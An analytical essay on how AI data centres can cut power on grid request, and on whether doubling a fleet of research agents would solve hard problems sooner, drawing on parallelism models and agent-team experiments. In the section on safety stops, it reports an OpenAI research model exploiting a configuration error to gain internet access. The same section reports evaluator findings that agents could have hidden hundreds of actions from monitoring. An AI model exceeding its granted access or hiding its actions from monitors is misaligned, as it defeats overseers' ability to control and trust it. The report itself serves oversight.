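In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) report another trial, which ran 96 newer Blackwell Ultra chips in London for five days and drew 130 kilowatts. The British grid company National Grid and a research institute, EPRI, sent the site 22 requests, some without warning, containing more than 200 power targets. The site met every target. In a replay of a 2019 lightning strike, it cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds. It also held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. Important jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed the others.

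Williams and colleagues also tested moving work between sites. They limited the power of 80 H100 chips in Virginia for three hours, and a routing system sent some of the requests to a matching group of chips in Chicago. Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kilowatts, and the wait for a reply's first token grew by about 30 milliseconds in Virginia. They describe the requests as live traffic, although a benchmarking tool generated them. The method needs spare chips at the second site, so a fleet that keeps all its chips busy could not use it.

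Emerald AI sells the software, and its staff led both papers. The sites were also small, and a 400-megawatt fleet would draw about 3,000 times as much power as the London group. None of the trials ran long agent sessions with tools. The closest match was batch inference, which produces text with no user waiting, and the software could slow or pause it. This suggests that agents working on a conjecture would be among the easier loads to curtail, even though planners often treat training as flexible and inference as urgent.

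At a larger scale, Google has announced that it can cut more than a gigawatt of capacity on request, according to TechRadar's *Google, Nvidia, and Emerald AI launch Alliance to advance data centers*.

A cut of 25% would not always be enough. Colangelo and colleagues write that cutting AI sites' power use by roughly a quarter for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 gigawatts of new load. The Duke study finds about that much room at 0.5% curtailment, but the new load would have to be cut by more than a quarter in 71 of the 177 curtailed hours. Sites that could manage only 25% would need batteries or generators to cover the rest of the cut.

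### Why operators hesitate to switch off

Idle chips are expensive because stopping them saves only the electricity. The vLLM team, which develops a widely used program for serving models, puts the full cost of 12 GB300 chips at $27.72 an hour, or $2.31 each. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, this comes to nearly $1,300 per megawatt-hour used, close to the $1,200 from Epoch AI's model.

Norris and colleagues give several reasons why few data centres have joined programmes that reward customers for cutting demand. The payments are modest, and operators who promise uninterrupted service can face contractual penalties for interrupting it. Sites with many tenants would also have to agree on who cuts and who gets paid.

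Earlier access to power is a much larger reward than any payment. A site that connects one year sooner gains as much running time as it would lose in a hundred years of 1% curtailment. It is less certain that flexible sites will connect sooner. In June 2026, data centres and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*). That September, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched an alliance to promote flexible data centres. It will lobby for faster and larger grid connections in return for using less power at peak times, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA and Google's new coalition*.

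In Phoenix, the software left real-time services untouched because a user waiting for an answer would notice the delay. An operator whose agents share a site with such services can pause the agents and keep the services running.

An operator can also draw less from the grid without stopping anything. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, lists stored energy and on-site generation among the options. Batteries that could run a 400-megawatt fleet for two and a half hours would cost about $115 million before installation, at $115 per kilowatt-hour. At 10% of that price per year, the annual cost would be about $12 million, compared with $42 million of lost chip time if the fleet stopped for 1% of the year. If it stopped for only 0.25% of the year, the loss would be about $11 million, so pausing the agents would be slightly cheaper. These batteries would not cover an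 unusually long cut.

### When a fleet stops for safety

Operators also stop agents for reasons unrelated to power. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and tool-using work with its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Agents have to call tools, so this kind of pause stops a fleet.

OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, after a security overhaul and new restrictions on internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that internal inference with these models resumed the same day.

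An eleven-day pause loses 3% of a year, three times the loss from 1% curtailment. Batteries can't shorten such a pause, and nobody knows at the start how long it will last. The operator can use the chips for other work in the meantime, such as serving customers with less capable models. If the agents later resume on a different model, they can reuse the text of each session but not their saved caches, because a cache works only with the model that made it.

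New safeguards can also change what the agents can do. Agents without internet access would have to work from an offline collection of papers, as they did in the FrontierMath Erdős tests.

Further stops seem likely as outsiders examine these systems. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

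## Whether more power would solve hard problems sooner

An operator with enough chips could double a fleet of one million agents by doubling its power. That would take the fleet from 40 to 80 megawatts if each agent uses 40 watts, or from 400 to 800 megawatts if each uses 400 watts. Whether the larger fleet would solve a problem sooner depends on how the work divides among the agents.

### Independent attempts

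In the simplest case, every agent tries to solve the whole problem alone. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds ($p = 0.001$) and each attempt takes 72 hours, the time limit in the FrontierMath Erdős tests. If every attempt in a round fails, the operator starts another round.

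| Agents | Chance of a solution in the first round | Average wait for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.2 years |
| 100 | 9.5% | 32 days |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.7 days |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3 days |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 3 days |

Doubling a fleet of 100 agents nearly halves the wait for a solution. Beyond 10,000 agents, doubling the fleet doesn't shorten the wait, because no attempt finishes in less than 72 hours. Real attempts vary in length, so a very large fleet would have a slightly better chance of an unusually quick success.

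A million agents would make about 122 million attempts in a year, so doubling the fleet matters most for problems that are far harder than this one:

| Attempts that succeed | Solved within a year by 1 million agents | By 2 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 70% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows $p$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, for an unsolved conjecture. Suppose it is equally likely to fall within each of the twelve factors of ten between one in a trillion and one. Doubling the number of attempts covers another 0.3 of a factor of ten, which raises the chance of a solution by about 2.5 percentage points.

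### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when all the agents run the same model. An average success rate of one in a thousand could mean that each agent has a 0.1% chance of solving any conjecture, or that it has a 10% chance on 1% of conjectures and no chance on the rest. In the first case, a thousand agents have a 63% chance of solving a given conjecture. In the second, the chance is about 1% whether there are a thousand agents or ten thousand.

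An agent has no chance of finding a proof if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces. A small number of failures can't distinguish this case from one where the chance is merely low. Epoch AI's 172 failed attempts on 56 Erdős conjectures are consistent with a success rate of one in a hundred, one in a billion or zero.

*Athanor* (2026) describes a long campaign in which four agents worked on improving a language model. Within the first hour, all four were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples. They later tried alternatives, which scored lower, so the shared choice may have been good. But the agents also shared the weakness of rarely checking whether the answers in their training data were correct.

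The case for parallel attempts depends on how different they are. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force that parallel development is most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, prototypes are cheap and it is very uncertain which alternative is best. An operator can vary the attempts by using several models or assigning different approaches, which takes little extra power.

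### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit for work that contains a sequence of dependent steps. If a share $s$ of the work must happen in sequence and $N$ agents divide the rest equally, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}$$

If 5% of the work is sequential, 100 agents finish 16.8 times as fast as one agent and 1,000 finish 19.6 times as fast. The speed-up cannot exceed 20 times, however many agents there are.

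If a problem would take one agent 20 years, including one year of steps that must be done one after another, a million agents splitting the rest would finish in a year and ten minutes. Adding another million would save five minutes. The second million would cut the total time by at least a quarter only if no more than about one hour in every million hours of work were sequential.

### Duplicated work

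Agents can also waste effort by duplicating each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a test in which three agents worked in parallel on a program that reads XML files. When they had no assigned tasks, all three wrote the same missing feature, and none of the versions improved the score. Similar overlaps occurred in both repeats.

Economists often represent duplication by assuming that the speed of progress grows as the number of researchers to a power below one:

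$$\text{speed of progress} \propto N^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda < 1$$

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that the speed of progress grows with the number of agents raised to the power 3/4. A million agents would then make progress as fast as about 32,000 agents that never duplicated each other's work. Doubling the fleet would multiply the speed by $2^{0.75}$, or about 1.68, so a problem that would have taken a year would take about seven months. With an exponent of 1/2, it would take about eight and a half months.

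The exponent is uncertain for a fleet this size. According to the same analysis, human research effort grew about 4% a year between 1930 and 2015, which gives little evidence about the effect of a sudden jump to a million researchers. The analysis also suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might take the most divisible tasks first, which would lower the exponent as the fleet grew.

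Every copy of a model is as able as the first, whereas a growing field of human researchers may have to recruit less able people. But copies think more alike than people do, so they are more likely to duplicate each other's work.

### Trammell's ceiling

With a fixed exponent, enough agents could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

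He proposes that useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities:

$$\text{useful effort} = \min(\text{research inputs},\ \text{parallelization technology})$$

Research inputs are the researchers and their equipment. Parallelization technology is whatever lets them divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a good simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of agents.

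Trammell applies this to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, it never holds progress back, and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
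- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

For an operator with a fixed problem, the limit is the number of agents that current tools can usefully coordinate. If that number is 200,000, the other 800,000 agents in a fleet of a million add nothing, and power for a second million wouldn't help either.

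One reply is that AI agents should be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can all start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records of experiments. Trammell agrees, and expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling when AI takes over research. But he argues that the ceiling would still be finite, so a fleet that grew fast enough would reach it.

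Another reply, which Trammell also accepts, is that progress could come from smarter agents instead of more of them. Agents could become more varied, and Trammell thinks today's are much less varied than human teams. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Future models might also coordinate better by exchanging their internal states directly. None of these changes would remove the sequential steps inside an experiment, such as a training run in which each update depends on the last.

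Trammell doesn't claim to know how many agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping, and says that researchers have barely studied this. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time to find that number, and to see whether better coordination tools change it.

### Tests with up to 100 agents

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 12 tasks, ranging from writing faster code for AI chips to formalising a mathematical proof. A program scored every attempt. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and most tests used an open model with 27 billion weights.

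When agents worked independently, the first 50 achieved 81–100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues had all the agents work as one team, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64.

Ten separate teams of ten agents beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8–30%, and beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12. The agents in each team shared notes on a forum, and the operator kept the best team's result. In Trammell's terms, dividing the agents into teams is a parallelization technology, and it raised the ceiling without adding agents or time.

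Wang and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ independent attempts is expected to score about

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The expected best score grows very slowly as agents are added, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of their number. On the proof task, a single agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The formula gives 17 points for the best of 100 agents, close to the 19 measured. For the best of a million it gives 27, and a second million would add 0.6. But 100 agents organized into ten teams of ten reached 54.8 points.

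A million agents is far outside the range that Wang and colleagues tested, and scores on the proof task did not follow a normal distribution closely. If a few agents occasionally do far better than the rest, a larger fleet would gain more than the formula predicts.

Giving each agent more time also had little effect. On a machine-learning task, the average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that this is because an agent sticks more closely to its earlier attempts as its session grows, making smaller and smaller changes.

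Tan and colleagues compared one agent with four parallel agents on the same total budget. The four did 21% better on a programming contest, but no better at improving the training of a small language model. Progress slowed in both setups well before the budget ran out.

Tan and colleagues then tried two ways of continuing with a team of agents that had stalled. When the agents kept their sessions, they improved the best score by 1.4% for $24.67. When they kept only the best solution and started new sessions, they improved the score by 9.2% for $15.32. The second method also needs less energy, because short sessions take less computing. This team gained more from a change in software than from extra power.

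The earlier study *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends mostly on the task. It tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with up to four agents. The best teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research different topics separately. On a planning task whose steps depended on one another, every kind of team did 39–70% worse. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

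Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less to work with. Their results show the losses from dividing a fixed budget. An operator who doubles the power has a larger budget to divide, so these losses don't mean that adding power would make a fleet worse.

Coordination also uses energy. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in software development, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Beyond that size, a fleet's energy use would grow faster than its number of agents.

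Researchers don't yet agree on how best to organise a team of agents. Wang and colleagues found that adding a manager who assigned the work lowered a team's scores. But in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles and shared results wrote chip programs that ran in 2–28% less time than those from independent agents. The largest of all these tests used 100 agents, which would draw 40 kilowatts at 400 watts each, and nobody has published a comparable test with a million agents.

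### Compute for experiments

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for the agents that plan them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this would stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI software without new hardware. It uses a standard production formula from economics:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

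Here $Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is computing power, $L$ is the amount of thinking by people and AI, and all three equal 1 today. The number $\rho$ describes how well one input can replace the other. When it is negative, each input limits how much the other can raise $Y$. In that case, if $K$ stays at 1 and $L$ grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and $Y$ approaches $(1/2)^{1/\rho}$.

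With $\rho = -0.2$, that limit is about 30 times today's speed. The limit is very sensitive to $\rho$. A value of $-0.4$, based on American manufacturing, gives about 6 times, while $-0.1$ gives about 1,000 times.

The author of the Forethought note doubts that a cap near 30 applies, for several reasons:

- Economists estimated $\rho$ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. Applying it to AI research means extending the formula over many factors of ten.
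- The estimates describe more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.
- More efficient algorithms would allow more experiments on the same chips, so the number of experiments would not stay fixed.
- Over longer periods, industries find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, which brings $\rho$ closer to zero.

He also finds the cap implausibly low, because an unlimited supply of very capable researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early. He bases this argument mainly on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers. He thinks $\rho$ most likely lies between $-0.2$ and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that AI software could improve at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

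Forethought's argument is about a fixed amount of hardware, but an operator with more power can add hardware. Suppose agents already do a thousand times as much thinking as goes into AI research today, and $\rho$ is $-0.2$. The formula gives a speed 10.4 times today's. Doubling the agents alone would raise it to 11.9 times, and doubling the computing for experiments as well would raise it to 20.9 times. The stronger the bottleneck, the more an operator gains by using new power for experiments instead of agents.

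### Tasks that agents can't do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers a different shortage. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks that are all necessary, and AI can do only a share $\alpha$ of them. People do the rest. Even with unlimited agents, research output cannot exceed its level without AI by more than a factor of

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

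where $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At his estimate of 0.61, the limit is about 6 if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90%.

In the model, when AI can do only half the tasks, doubling a large fleet adds little to research output. If agents already did the work of 100 researchers for every human researcher, doubling that to 200 would raise output by about 3%. Making the agents capable of more tasks would raise it much more.

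Tadepalli finds the opposite for AI research in the long run. He estimates that, at recent rates of progress, the share of tasks AI can do is growing fast enough to sustain an explosion, and that the agents' efficiency is more likely to hold it back. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. His model assumes fixed computing for the agents and leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it doesn't show how that figure would change with more power.

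### OpenAI's spending and hours

OpenAI's figures are the best public evidence of what happens when a research organisation rapidly increases its use of agents. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, reads them as showing steeply diminishing returns. The median researcher's daily spending rose from $14 in late March to over $600 by mid-August. By his account, this 40-fold increase only tripled work-hours.

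The original figures don't support that comparison. The 40 is the growth in spending, but the three is a ratio from mid-August, when OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the agents worked in March. If they worked a tenth of the human total then, agent hours grew 31-fold, almost as fast as spending.

A fairer comparison starts in June. OpenAI reports that agents had worked fewer total hours than people until then, so the ratio of agent hours to human hours more than tripled by mid-August. Median spending rose about fourfold in the same period, from $150, a figure Willison read from OpenAI's chart. The two grew at similar rates, though the spending is for the median researcher and the hours are for the whole research organisation.

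Neither figure measures research results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* stresses that the 3.1 figure counts running time, including the time of helpers that other agents start, so it doesn't mean that agents did three days of human research in a day.

OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

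### Checking results

Running many attempts helps only if someone can recognise the successful one. Every task in the tests by Wang and colleagues had an automatic scorer. Lean checks formal proofs automatically, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement of a conjecture means what mathematicians intended.

Without such software, checking becomes the limit almost immediately. A million agents on 72-hour attempts would produce a million candidate proofs every three days. If an expert needed an hour to check each one, a single round would take 500 years of full-time work, and doubling the number of agents would double that.

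When correct solutions are rare, even a very accurate checker may accept mostly false ones. Suppose one attempt in 100 million succeeds, and the checker accepts one false proof in a million. It would accept about 100 false proofs for every true one. A stricter checker would improve that ratio, but doubling the fleet would produce both kinds of proof twice as fast and leave the ratio unchanged.

### Physical experiments and other delays

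Adding agents does not make a robot, a telescope or a cell culture work faster. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents taught robots new skills, and adding more agents greatly reduced the time needed, but each new agent came with its own robot. Agents sharing one robot would have had to take turns using it.

Even research done entirely on computers can involve long waits. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent several weeks designing and testing AI models. It spent about 90% of that time waiting for chips or for training runs to finish, so even an infinitely fast agent would have cut the total time by only about 10%. More chips, and the power to run them, could have shortened the wait for chips, but not necessarily the training runs.

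Review processes also delay research, regardless of equipment. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points out that approvals for research on people, animals and dangerous microbes take many months, and that revising a paper after peer review can take years. Agents may prepare better applications, but more power for data centres will not make a monthly approval committee meet more often.

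These delays matter far more in some fields than in others. For this reason, Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* treats the strength of bottlenecks as one of the three main factors in how much AI can speed up a field, along with the share of tasks AI can do and how productive it is at them.

### What a second million agents would buy

The table shows how long a million-agent fleet would take to find a solution before and after its operator doubles its power and chips, using the added capacity only to run more agents. It assumes that the original fleet would need a year, except in the rows on independent attempts and missing ideas.

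| What the work is like | 1 million agents | 2 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cases of equal size | 12 months | 6 months |
| Independent attempts, 1 in 100 million succeeds | about 300 days | about 150 days |
| Independent attempts, 1 in 1,000 succeeds | 3 days | 3 days |
| Duplicated effort, exponent of 3/4 | 12 months | 7.1 months |
| Duplicated effort, exponent of 1/2 | 12 months | 8.5 months |
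| 5% of the work is sequential | 12 months | 12 months, less 5 minutes |
| Current tools can coordinate fewer than a million agents | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fixed compute for experiments, as in the Forethought example | 12 months | 10.5 months |
| People must do half of the tasks, as in the Tadepalli example | 12 months | 11.7 months |
| The solution needs an idea that the model can't produce | never | never |

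An unsolved conjecture could fit several of these rows. Agents might search independently for a promising idea, then need a long series of steps, each depending on earlier ones, to turn it into a proof. More agents would shorten the search but would have almost no effect on how long those steps take.

The operator could instead use the extra power to make each agent faster. In Epoch AI's model, a rack's total output stays about the same, up to a point, when fewer, faster agents share it. Twice as many racks could therefore run the original million agents at about 60 tokens a second instead of 30. If the sequential steps are mostly reasoning, with little waiting for tools, the problem that is 5% sequential would take six months instead of twelve.

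But the operator could get nearly the same result on that problem without the extra power by running half a million agents at twice the speed.
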